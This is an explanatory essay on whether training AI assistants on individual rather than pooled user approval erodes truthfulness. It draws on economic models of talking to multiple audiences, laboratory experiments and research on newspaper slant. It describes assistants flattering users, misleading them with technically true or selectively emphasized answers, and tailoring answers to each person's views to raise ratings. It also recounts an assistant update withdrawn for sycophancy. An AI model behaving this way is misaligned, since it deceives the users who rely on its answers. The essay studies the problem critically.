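# Does optimizing for individual users' approval erode truthfulness more than optimizing for aggregate approval?

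## Whose approval counts, and who hears the answer

Newspapers, political campaigns, social media platforms and AI companies all depend on approval, meaning any sign that a person liked an output, such as a rating, a vote, a click, a purchase or continued use. A newspaper editor prints one front page for every reader and watches total sales, while a company that runs an AI assistant such as ChatGPT can give each user a different answer and record how that user reacts. This difference may matter for truthfulness, which means saying what the evidence supports, even when the listener would prefer otherwise. Speakers who must say the same thing to people who disagree with each other may lose one group's approval by flattering another, but speakers who can tell each person something different don't have this problem.

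An assistant can fail to be truthful without saying anything false. Suppose a man shows an assistant his business plan for a café and asks whether it is any good. The menu is original, but the rent is more than the café could plausibly earn. The assistant replies only that the menu is original and that the plan shows real commitment. Both statements are true, but the man concludes that the plan is sound. Anthropic counts this as deception in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It defines deception as trying to create a false belief that the person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The methods it forbids include "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis".

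The constitution gives an example of being kind without deceiving. Someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Saying that nothing could have helped would be comforting but false. The assistant can instead point out that hindsight brings a clarity the owner did not have at the time. Like the café answer, this reply is selective in what it emphasizes, but it doesn't create a false belief, whereas the café answer misleads the man about what he asked, just before he spends his savings on it.

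Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or good judgment call for correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), counts only inappropriate agreement, since a model should affirm correct claims. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by whether affirming the user has displaced independent judgment, so it includes cases without a factual error, such as the café example.

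Some researchers measure narrower kinds of sycophancy. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that answers 5 shows sycophantic agreement, while one that tells the user they are fantastic shows sycophantic praise, whether or not the sum is right. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly separates "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts towards the user's, from "social" sycophancy, where the model may flatter the user but keep its judgment. So a study that counts compliments and a study that counts wrong answers can reach different conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

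### How ratings train a language model

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a large body of writing, and then train it on examples of good answers. After that, they train it on approval, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Optimizing for approval begins with a rater, who reads a prompt and two answers and marks which is better. The preferred answer need not be correct. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it only has to be better than the alternatives shown.

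From many such comparisons developers build a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Training adjusts these numbers until the gap between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other. If the scores are r(A) and r(B), the standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the scores to the raters' choices averages over the raters. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85, regardless of who the other 30 were or how strongly they felt. The standard reward model Lambert describes takes the prompt and the answer as input, but no information about the rater.

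In the last step, optimization, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a loop with several reward signals, covering correctness, safety, and whether users like the answers. In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to those signals. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

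The raters vary a good deal. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, though nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI ratings in the latest ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets that collected ratings differently. In one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In another, real users voted on answers on an open website. The third used annotators in five countries and was meant to capture diverse values.

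Feedback is self-rated when the person who wrote the question, rather than an independent rater, also rates the answer. Lambert reports that the AI researcher John Schulman has raised the question of whether to separate the two roles to avoid sycophancy. Commercial pressure favors self-rated feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that clicks from users cost the provider nothing, and that training on them fits the aim of keeping users satisfied and could make answers better suited to each person.

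### Personalization and memory

Personalization means changing outputs according to information about the person who receives them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studies personalization that happens when the model answers. The model has not been trained on the user, but before answering it reads a memory profile, which is a stored description of that user. In the experiment, the profile came from either summaries of the user's earlier conversations or a survey about their life and character.

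OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take that preference into account when it answers. Its memory at first consisted of notes that it saved during a conversation, often because the user had told it to remember something. Since April 2025, it has also compiled memories in the background from past chats. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, treats memory as a feature of all three assistants.

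A more thorough method personalizes the model during training. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used ratings that 1,500 people had given to model answers two years earlier to train a model that learns a short numerical code for each person and is given that code before the person's question. Each code is a mixture of components shared by all users, so it still depends partly on other people's ratings. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on everyone's pooled ratings, and 530 of the original raters came back to try both. Commercial assistants mostly use a simpler method, adding information about the user to the model's instructions.

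### Three questions inside one

"Individual versus aggregate approval" sounds like one choice, but it bundles three.

- Whose approval is the target? It can be individual approval, from the one person who receives the output, or aggregate approval, averaged or summed over many people.
- Can the output differ from person to person? If everyone in the audience receives the same output, it is a common message.
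- Can a person see what others heard? If not, the output is a private message.

A message tailored to one audience can still be visible to others. If a party prints different leaflets for two neighbouring streets, neighbours can compare them, and a contradiction may become a story in the local paper. Online microtargeting, which sends different political messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them, mostly removes this opportunity to compare.

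| Case | Whose approval is the target? | Can the output differ from person to person? | Can a person see what others heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | All readers together | No | Yes, everyone has the same edition |
| Targeted political advert | The chosen group or individual | Yes | Rarely, unless the platform keeps a public archive |
| Personalized feed | Each user | Yes, in which posts appear and in what order | In part: many posts are public, but each person's selection is not |
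| Assistant trained on average ratings | Many raters together | Yes, it depends on what the user writes | No |
| Assistant with memory | Usually many raters together | Yes, it also depends on the stored profile | No |
| Model trained on one user's ratings | That user | Yes | No |

An assistant trained on average ratings is hard to classify because its target is aggregate, like the newspaper's, but it answers each user privately. Suppose half of all users believe a claim, half reject it, and people approve only of answers that match their own view. Giving everyone the same answer, true or false, then wins approval from half of them. A model that infers each user's opinion from the wording of the question, and agrees with it, wins approval from everyone. The policy with the best average rating is therefore to flatter each user separately, even if training never targets any individual's rating.

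Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their own pooled model could do a mild form of this. People with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model can learn some tailoring from the questions alone. A memory profile allows more tailoring because it can supply the user's opinion when the question doesn't reveal it.

"Aggregate approval" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. For a newspaper, it is many people's reaction to the same message, while for an assistant it is the average of many reactions to separate private messages, and no user has to hear what someone else wanted to hear.

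### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that individual approval erodes truthfulness more can be set out like this.

1. People want to hear different things.
2. A common message must serve them all.
3. Under those conditions, a pleasing falsehood loses more approval than it gains.
4. Personalization removes the need for a common message.

If all four hold, a speaker who sends private messages has a reason to flatter that a speaker with a common message lacks. Economists have worked out a formal version with two audiences, but simple arithmetic shows where the weight falls. Suppose a falsehood pleases a share p of the audience, each of whom gives g more approval than they would have given the truth, while everyone else gives l less. As a common message the falsehood loses approval overall when

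p × g < (1 − p) × l

Suppose a falsehood gains 1 unit of approval from each person it pleases (g = 1) and loses 2 from each person it displeases (l = 2). If everyone hears the same message and the falsehood pleases 60% of them, it gains an average of 0.6 per person and loses 0.8, so the speaker does better with the truth. At 70% it gains 0.7 and loses 0.6, so the speaker does better with the falsehood. With private messages, the speaker can send the falsehood only to the share p who like it, which gains p × g and loses nothing at any value of p. A common message therefore protects against this particular falsehood only if it displeases enough of the audience. A vague message that offends nobody might win more approval than either the falsehood or the truth.

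Two kinds of evidence would support the claim that people want to hear different things: groups that rate the same answer in opposite ways, and people who clearly prefer a model fitted to their own ratings. Kirk and colleagues found only weak evidence of the second. On a 100-point scale, people rated the model trained on pooled ratings 4.33 points above an ordinary one, and the individually fitted model only 1.46 points above the pooled one. People mostly liked the same things: specific answers, long answers and, with length held constant, more sycophantic ones. This is weaker evidence against that claim than it seems, because two people with opposite opinions who both enjoy agreement share a taste but want opposite answers. A pooled model can satisfy both of them, which may be part of why fitting the individual added so little. The method may also have extracted little from each person's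 ratings.

The claim that a common message must serve everyone is weakest where people choose which messages they hear. A partisan newspaper prints one edition, but most people who would object to it never buy it. Evidence that outlets or speakers slant less as their audiences become more mixed would support the claim. Wording that one group hears as a promise and another hardly notices would count against it.

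A researcher testing whether a pleasing falsehood loses more approval than it gains needs reactions from the people it offends as well as those it pleases. The premise that the loss is larger fails if nearly everyone likes the falsehood, or if those who would mind cannot tell that it is false. Ratings of AI answers give only a rough idea of the gain. In the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A modest gain would make the premise easier to satisfy. The same ratings don't measure the loss, because no rater was judging an answer written to please somebody else.

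The premise that personalization frees a speaker from the common message is the easiest of the four to test by experiment. Researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without a user profile, and see whether the substance of the answer changes or only its tone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with 14 models and found more inappropriate agreement when a matching profile came directly before the question. In 2025, OpenAI had reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Studies that follow people over time need a comparison group without personalization. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues with 992 participants, several changes in how people dealt with the assistant came mainly from repeated use, but would have looked like effects of personalization in a simple before-and-after comparison. Evidence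 against the premise could come from users who compare their answers, or from developers who hold factual content fixed and vary only the style. Tailoring can also make the substance of an answer more accurate. For example, an assistant that knows about a user's penicillin allergy should give that user different advice about antibiotics.

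## When one message to a mixed audience keeps a speaker honest

A politician can meet conservative and liberal voters together or separately, and the choice affects what either group has reason to believe. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a very simple model of that choice. One speaker knows which of two states of the world is true. Two listeners don't, and each must choose between two actions, one suited to each state. The speaker can claim anything. Economists call such claims cheap talk because they are free to make, bind nobody and can't be checked.

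Another of their examples is a firm that talks to a bond-rating agency and to its own union. Let state 1 be a good year for profits and state 2 a bad one. In either state, the firm wants the agency to think the year was good, which would raise the firm's rating, and the union to think it was bad, which would lower the wage demand.

In a good year, the firm gains v1 if the agency acts on the truth rather than its opposite. In a bad year, it gains v2. The firm's corresponding gains when the union acts on the truth are w1 and w2. A negative number means that the firm would rather leave that listener with the wrong belief. Suppose that v = (3, −1) and w = (−1, 3).

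With these numbers, the firm can't talk honestly to either listener in private. If the agency believed whatever it heard, the firm would claim a good year even after a bad one, because telling the truth would lower its payoff by 1. The agency can work this out, so it ignores the claim every year. The union also ignores the firm, which would claim a bad year to it even after a good one. The firm deceives nobody, but neither listener learns anything from its claims.

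A public claim reaches both listeners, so the firm has to add up the consequences. In a good year the truth earns 3 from the agency and loses 1 with the union. In a bad year it loses 1 with the agency and earns 3 from the union. The truth is worth 2 more than the lie in either year, so both listeners can believe what they hear. In general, honest talk is possible

- in private with one listener, if v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0 (or, for the other listener, w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0)
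- in public, if v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. The numbers in this table illustrate them.

| Case | v | w | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Both listeners | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (−1, 1) | One listener | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | Neither | Yes |
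| Subversion | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | One listener | No |
| No communication | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | Neither | No |

The firm with its rating agency and its union is a case of mutual discipline. If a second rating agency replaces the union, v and w are both (3, −1), and the sums are 6 and −2. The firm wants both agencies to think the year was good, so it gains from lying to them together as well as separately. Adding more agencies would increase that gain. An audience whose members all want the same falsehood does not keep a speaker honest, however large it is.

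Subversion occurs when adding a second listener prevents a speaker from being honest with the first. With v = (1, 1), the speaker would tell the first listener the truth in private. Adding a second listener with w = (−3, 1) brings the sum in state 1 down to −2, so the speaker can't be honest with either listener in public. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, which may be less frank if the candidate will read them, and summit meetings, where leaders trying to please the public at home may stop telling each other anything. In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private can also be honest in public, because adding numbers that aren't negative never gives a negative one.

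Mutual discipline requires more than opposite temptations. Suppose that every year a good rating is worth 3 to the firm and a low wage demand is worth 2. Then v = (3, −3), w = (−2, 2), and the sums are 1 and −1. The rating always matters more, so the firm would claim a good year every year and nobody would believe it. Honest public talk was possible in the earlier example because the rating mattered more in good years and the wage demand mattered more in bad ones. If the stakes are the same in good and bad years, honest public talk requires the two temptations to be exactly equal.

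Even where honest talk is possible, the speaker may not want it, although listeners in the model always do. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance, and will leave if she learns that she has lost. A boss who wants to keep both does best by revealing nothing, and may avoid speaking in front of both of them.

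### When the truth can be shaded

With only two states, a speaker either tells the truth or reverses it. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the truth be any number between 0 and 1, so the speaker can also distort it slightly. Each listener chooses a number in response. The speaker wants each number to match the truth, while each listener wants their own to equal the truth plus a personal bias.

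In a simple example, an engineer tells two towns how high to build their flood walls. Both need 100 cm, but one town likes to build 10 cm higher than it needs to, and the other 10 cm lower. The engineer counts the square of each error as a loss. If she announces 100 to both towns, the loss is 10² + 10² = 200. If she announces 90, the high-building town builds the right height, but the other town's wall is 20 cm too low, and the loss rises to 400. Understating the height in public does more harm with one town than good with the other. In private, she would want to tell the high-building town 90 and the other 110. Both towns would expect this and correct for it, she would want to distort her figures further, and the towns would stop believing her exact figures.

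Goltsman and Pavlov prove that a speaker addressing two listeners in public behaves as if facing a single listener whose bias is the average of theirs. With biases of −½ and ½, the average is zero, so the speaker can convey everything to both listeners in public, though nothing to either in private. With biases of 0 and ½, the unbiased listener learns the whole truth in private and the other learns nothing. Neither learns anything in public, because an average bias of ¼ is too large for any public statement to be informative.

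An earlier version of the paper, Goltsman and Pavlov's *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (2008), adds that equal and opposite biases allow full honesty in public, however large they are, and that the same logic applies to more than two listeners. This lets us calculate how balanced an audience has to be. If every member has a bias of either ½ or −½ and the speaker cares equally about each, the speaker can tell the whole truth to an audience split 50–50. At 60–40, the average bias is 0.1, and the speaker can credibly convey only whether the number lies above or below a single cut-off. At 75–25, the average reaches ¼ and public talk carries no information in this model, even though a quarter of the audience dissenting is a lot by the standards of most newspapers or political rallies.

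### Proof, and lies told to half the audience

All of this assumes that listeners can't check what they hear. In *Lobbying with two audiences*, Koessler (2008) lets the speaker prove claims. Mutual discipline then becomes impossible, and mutual subversion, which cheap talk rules out, becomes possible.

Suppose the firm can now show audited accounts. In private, it will show them to the agency in a good year and to the union in a bad one. The agency can therefore take a failure to show them as a sign of a bad year, and the union can take it as a sign of a good year. Both learn the truth, so a public message would add nothing. In public, the firm may prefer to withhold the accounts. Suppose proving a good year gains it 1 with the agency but loses it 3 with the union, while proving a bad year gains it 1 with the union but loses it 3 with the agency. Either proof leaves the firm worse off by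 2, so it may stay silent every year, and its silence then reveals nothing. A mixed audience therefore does most to keep a speaker honest when claims are hard to prove, such as a judgment about whether a café is likely to survive.

Tailored messages can do harm even when speakers must prove their claims, because speakers can still choose which truths to tell. In the model of *Electoral Competition with Strategic Disclosure* (2019), candidates' messages are always true, but each covers only one issue. Candidates who must send everyone the same message commit to efficient policies as long as some voters know the full platforms. If candidates can send different messages to different groups and few voters are well informed, they may promise projects that cost society more than they are worth.

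Private messages can also help a speaker whose listeners all agree with one another. In Salcedo (2019), *Persuading part of an audience*, a politician needs half the votes plus one from voters who all have the same preferences. Each will vote for her if he thinks she is more likely than not the better choice, and each starts out thinking the chance is, say, 40%. If she is the better choice, she tells every voter so. If she isn't, she picks a bare majority at random and privately tells them that she is.

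A voter who receives the message knows that it could be a lie. He also knows that he was certain to receive it if it was true and had only about a 50% chance of receiving it if it was false. His estimate therefore rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

and he votes for her. She wins every time, although she is the better choice only 40% of the time. The trick works for any starting belief between one third and one half.

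Her messages leave individual voters better informed. If they all ignored her and voted against her, each vote would be right 60% of the time. With her messages, each vote is right about 70% of the time, because nearly half the voters learn the truth when she is the worse choice. But the better candidate wins only 40% of the time instead of 60%. If the voters compared their messages, they would catch her at once.

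Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, reach a different conclusion about voting. In their model, the head of a committee needs a certain number of members to accept a proposal, and she never does better with private messages than with a common one. If she wants the proposal to pass, she privately sends each member whatever is most likely to win him over. The members know this, so they learn only that she wants it to pass. Under some simplifying assumptions, a common message does better only when two members each share some interests with her but conflict with each other. She can then gain one member's trust by publicly siding with him.

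The two models differ in what the speaker wants. Salcedo's politician gains nothing from votes beyond a bare majority, so she can tell everyone else the truth, which makes her lies believable. The committee head always benefits from one more vote, because there is a small chance that any member will vote at random. An AI company that wants every user to approve looks more like the committee head. Du and colleagues note that their result depends on the speaker being unable to commit to a reporting rule in advance. Earlier work found that private messages serve the speaker better when the speaker can fully commit.

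### What people did in the laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the original model on 48 Princeton students in four sessions. In each round, the sender saw a coin toss and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", which did not have to be true. The listener then chose an action, and both earned points that they later exchanged for money. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in groups of three, where both listeners saw the same message. Partners and roles changed at random every round. Each three-person game combined two of the earlier two-person games, so the researchers could see the effect of adding a second listener.

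| Case | Truthful messages in private, with each listener | Truthful messages in public | Predicted in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% and 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | 72% and 63% | 56% | 50% |

A rate of 50% means that the message is no more informative than a coin toss. Senders changed their behavior in the predicted direction in every case, and the rise from 43% and 63% to 94% is especially clear laboratory evidence on this question. Subversion was weaker than predicted. This may be partly because a sender gained only 5 points, or 20 cents, if both listeners believed the lie, and many people will give up that much to avoid lying.

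The listeners did less well. In the two private games behind the mutual discipline case, they followed the message 81% and 85% of the time, although they should have ignored it. In the one-sided discipline game, the listener whose interests clashed with the sender's followed the message only 17% of the time, although it was true 92% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think these listeners considered only their own relationship with the sender and forgot that the other listener was keeping the sender honest. They made fewer such mistakes as the rounds went on.

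A second experiment, by Hernán González and colleagues (2013), also found that speaking in public makes speakers more honest, but the effect was much weaker than the model predicts. Their analysis suggests that people think fewer steps ahead when they speak in public to two listeners.

Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, in *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (2026), added uncertainty about whose interests the sender shares. They ran the experiment in Vienna with 432 participants and based their main analysis on 144 of them. Each group had one sender, two voters from a majority and one from a minority with opposite interests. The sender shared the majority's interests two thirds of the time, and at first the voters could not tell whether their sender did.

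When senders had to give all voters the same message, those on the majority's side told the minority voter the truth more often, up from 60% to 85%. Senders on the minority's side told that voter the truth less often, down from 70% to 40%, because a lie meant for the majority now reached the minority voter too. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and neither group of voters earned significantly more. The common message did help when voters also knew whose interests the sender shared. Compared with tailored messages from unidentified senders, the minority voter's average earnings rose from about 62 points to 77, and the majority voters' from about 68 to 76.

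### From listeners to ratings

Most people who rate an AI assistant's answers approve of what pleases them and don't analyze the assistant's motives. Suppose two neighbors, Ana and Ben, each ask an assistant how a new cycle lane has affected local shops. In fact, trade hardly changed. Ana cycles and would like to hear that trade went up, while Ben owns a shop and would like to hear that the lane ruined trade. They each rate the possible answers from 0 to 1.

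| Answer | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade hardly changed (true) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The lane raised trade (false) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The lane ruined trade (false) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If Ana and Ben must receive the same answer, the truthful answer scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5. If they can receive different answers, the assistant scores highest by telling Ana that trade went up and Ben that the lane ruined it, for an average of 0.9.

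The truth can easily lose its lead when everyone gets the same answer. A falsehood wins if it pleases a large enough share of the audience (here, more than five eighths) or if the others don't mind it much. If Ben rated Ana's preferred falsehood 0.4 instead of 0.1, it would average 0.65 and beat the truth. The truth also has to be tolerable to both sides. If Ana and Ben each rated it below 0.5, either falsehood would beat it.

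The private answers depend on assumptions as well. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which might keep a speaker honest even in private. Suppose that Ana sometimes discovers a falsehood before she rates it, and then gives it 0. Once she catches more than one falsehood in three, flattering her gets a lower average rating than telling her the truth. She could probably catch that many if the answers were about arithmetic. The man with the café plan can't, because he rates the answer long before he finds out whether the café makes money.

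Private messages harm raters differently from rational listeners. The rating agency in the original model knows that the firm always wants to look profitable, so it learns nothing from the firm in private, but it isn't misled. Ana is misled because she takes the answer at face value. The behavior of the students who followed worthless messages more than 80% of the time suggests that real people probably fall between the two. In *Microtargeting, voters’ unawareness, and democracy* (2025), the theory behind the Vienna experiment, tailored messages harm voters, and so does voters' unawareness of who is behind them, but only unawareness can change who wins an election.

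A common message can also mislead. In the original model, public talk is honest because the speaker's stakes depend on which state is true. The firm cares more about its rating in good years and more about wages in bad ones. Ana's and Ben's ratings, however, depend only on what they like to hear. If the lane really had raised trade and they still rated each answer the same way, the best-rated common answer would still be that trade hardly changed. That answer would now be false, so neither of them would learn the truth, whereas Ana would learn it if they got separate answers.

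## When a mixed audience does not produce the truth

In the cycle lane example, a truthful answer beat flattery because Ana and Ben had to share it. The conditions were favorable: they wanted opposite falsehoods, neither could get an answer elsewhere, and nobody offered them a vague one. For newspapers and politicians, one of these conditions is often missing.

### The slant that readers will pay for

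In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) imagine two newspapers covering a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work, and prints a photograph of a long line for benefits. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by just 0.2 percent, and prints a photograph of a smiling stock market strategist. Neither story contains a false statement, but the first leaves out the earlier rate and the second leaves out the current one.

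In their model, a newspaper receives data d about the economy, adds a slant s, and reports n = d + s. A reader who believes b and pays a price P gets this much satisfaction from the paper:

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

The basic value of reading the news is ū. The number χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much they dislike news that contradicts their belief. If φ is zero, the reader wants only information, so newspapers have no reason to slant the news.

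For any other reader, the ideal slant is the one that makes χs² + φ(d + s − b)² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives χs + φ(d + s − b) = 0, so

s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

The report is then a weighted average of the data and the reader's belief. Suppose that 0 stands for an average economy and positive numbers for a good one. The data are 0.4, the reader believes 1, and χ and φ both equal 1. A truthful report of 0.4 lowers the paper's value to the reader by 0.6² = 0.36 because the news is unwelcome. A report of 1 matches the reader's belief but lowers the value by the same 0.36 because it is slanted. A report of 0.7 lowers the value by only 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the reader will pay most for a paper whose report is halfway between the data and the reader's belief.

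### When everyone wants the same story

If all readers believe 1, a single newspaper reports 0.7. If a second paper opens, it also reports 0.7, and the two share the readers. Competition lowers the price but does not change the slant, however many papers enter. Adding a second rating agency to the firm's audience in the previous section did not help either.

Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this kind of shared error in reporting on foreign countries and crime, where most readers in a country may hold similar views. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), Mullainathan gave the example of the period after September 11, when hardly anyone in America was asking whether US actions had led to the attacks. On such topics, he said, a person could watch both liberal and conservative channels and still miss some of the facts.

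Shared tastes, such as the liking for sycophancy that Kirk and colleagues found, cause the same problem for an assistant trained on average ratings. If nearly every rater enjoys hearing that their business plan is good, collecting more ratings measures that taste more precisely but does not correct it.

### When each side gets its own newspaper

If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper that wants to sell to all of them slants towards their average belief, 0. It reports data of 0.4 as 0.2, and data of 2 as 1. The optimists and pessimists balance each other, but the paper still understates good news. It is accurate only when the data match its readers' average belief, and it distorts surprising news the most. If beliefs are very far apart, the paper earns more by raising its price and giving up the readers at both ends.

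Two competing papers, by contrast, slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, although no reader holds a belief beyond −1 or 1. They report −0.55 and 0.95. Each paper can charge more when its position is far from its rival's. If both took the middle position, readers would switch for a tiny discount and the price would fall to zero. In this example, the price each can charge equals the distance between their positions, which is 3. A paper that moved towards the center would win some readers but have to charge less. A company that owned both papers would still cater to each side, but would have no reason to slant beyond the beliefs of the most extreme readers.

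Mullainathan and Shleifer also consider a "conscientious reader", who reads every paper. Suppose there are ten facts about the economy, six good and four bad. The optimistic paper prints all six good facts and one bad one, and the pessimistic paper prints all four bad facts and two good ones, so someone who reads both gets all ten. If both papers were optimistic and left out the same three bad facts, someone who read both would miss them.

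| Market (the data are 0.4) | Reports | What someone who reads everything learns |
|---|---|---|
| One paper, all readers believe 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two papers, all readers believe 1 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One paper, beliefs spread from −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two papers, beliefs spread from −1 to 1 | −0.55 and 0.95 | 0.4 |

This is why Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that diversity among readers matters more for accuracy than competition does. When readers agree, competition doesn't make reports more accurate. When they disagree, it gives the conscientious reader, who reads both papers, the whole truth, but people who read only one get the least accurate reports in the table. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on people reading both papers, on papers omitting facts but never inventing them, and on each paper printing what the other leaves out. If a paper only sometimes prints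 what the other omits, reading both helps less.

### Do newspapers follow their readers?

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) compared the news pages of 433 American dailies with speeches in Congress in 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats, referring to the same tax, said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper counted as leaning right if its wording resembled the Republicans'. The politics of potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant. The identity of the owner explained about 4%, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

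Slanted papers might also have shaped their readers' politics. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which predicts people's politics but is unlikely to depend on what newspapers print. Slant and readers' politics were still related. The researchers also found that, within a metropolitan area, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in zip codes with more Republicans. Papers therefore had a commercial reason to match their readers, and on average their slant was close to the most profitable level.

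This is good evidence that newspapers give readers the politics they want. It is of little use for judging whether a mixed readership makes a paper more accurate, because the index compares papers only with each other and has no benchmark for unbiased reporting. A paper whose wording falls halfway between the two parties may still leave out whatever both parties prefer not to discuss.

Most American cities now have one major paper, so the effects of competition are easier to see in older records. In *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, Shleifer (2015) reviews research on the early twentieth century, when many cities had several. Rival papers took different political sides to avoid competing for the same readers and advertisers, much as Shleifer's model with Mullainathan predicts.

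Shleifer also describes a rival model, by Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which competition reduces bias. Its readers want accurate news, but they trust an outlet more when it agrees with what they already believe, so papers slant their reports toward those beliefs to look reliable. Competition restrains them because inaccurate reporting damages their reputation in the long run. The two models make different assumptions about what readers want, and each probably describes some readers. Competition should help most where the truth comes out soon and readers care about it, as with an election forecast, and least where readers never learn the truth or don't want to.

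According to Shleifer, early research on internet news found that readers were less separated by ideology than many had feared. The average conservative's online news source was about as conservative as USA Today's website, and the average liberal's was about as liberal as CNN's. Two users of the same news site were less likely to share an ideology than two people living in the same zip code.

### The answer that offends nobody

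A mixed audience that can't split up may still reward a speaker for avoiding the question. Suppose a mayor knows that a new bypass has not reduced traffic in the town. Supporters and opponents of the bypass are both at a town meeting, so she tells them that traffic patterns are still settling down. Her answer is probably true and annoys nobody, but neither side learns that the bypass hasn't reduced traffic.

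*The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972), a study of elections, treats a vague position as a lottery over several precise ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, an incumbent might be at 4, while a vague challenger is equally likely to turn out to be at 2 or at 6. A voter at 2 is then sure to be 2 points from the incumbent, but has an even chance of being 0 or 4 points from the challenger. Whether the voter prefers the challenger depends on whether each extra point of distance adds more or less dissatisfaction than the one before.

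- If it grows with the square of the distance, the incumbent costs the voter 4 and the challenger costs 8 on average, so the voter chooses the incumbent.
- If it grows with the square root, the incumbent costs about 1.4 and the challenger costs 1 on average, so the voter takes the gamble.

A voter at 6 faces the same choice, so one vague platform can attract voters at both ends, even though they want opposite things. Voters at 4 stay with the incumbent, who already offers what they want. Vagueness therefore works best on a divided audience, where giving everyone the same message was supposed to keep speakers honest.

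Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested how real voters respond to ambiguity. They asked 1,001 American adults how much the government should spend on services, on a seven-point scale. Each participant then chose between pairs of candidates. One candidate took an exact position, such as a medium increase, while the other gave only a three-point range, such as an increase of unspecified size.

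Across 2,540 choices, the vague candidate won 50% of the time. When both candidates were equally close to the voter, the vague one won 48% of choices without party labels and 56% with them. Vague candidates did best among voters who stood exactly between the two candidates, winning 64% without labels and 62% with them. They won only 32% when their range of positions was centered on the precise candidate's position and there were no party labels. Vagueness was the only difference between the candidates there, which may have made it look like a fault.

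Party loyalty helped vague candidates. Participants guessed that a vague candidate from their own party stood about a third of a point closer to them than the middle of the range, but they were not significantly more pessimistic about vague candidates from the other party. As a result, switching from a precise position to a vague one gained a candidate about 5 percentage points among their own party's supporters, with no net loss among the other party's.

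Vagueness can also protect a politician after the election. Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson, in *Campaign promises political ambiguity and globalization*, point out that a vague promise is compatible with many later policies, so voters are unlikely to think the government has broken it. Politicians may never lose approval for a vague statement, as they may for a false one once people discover it is false.

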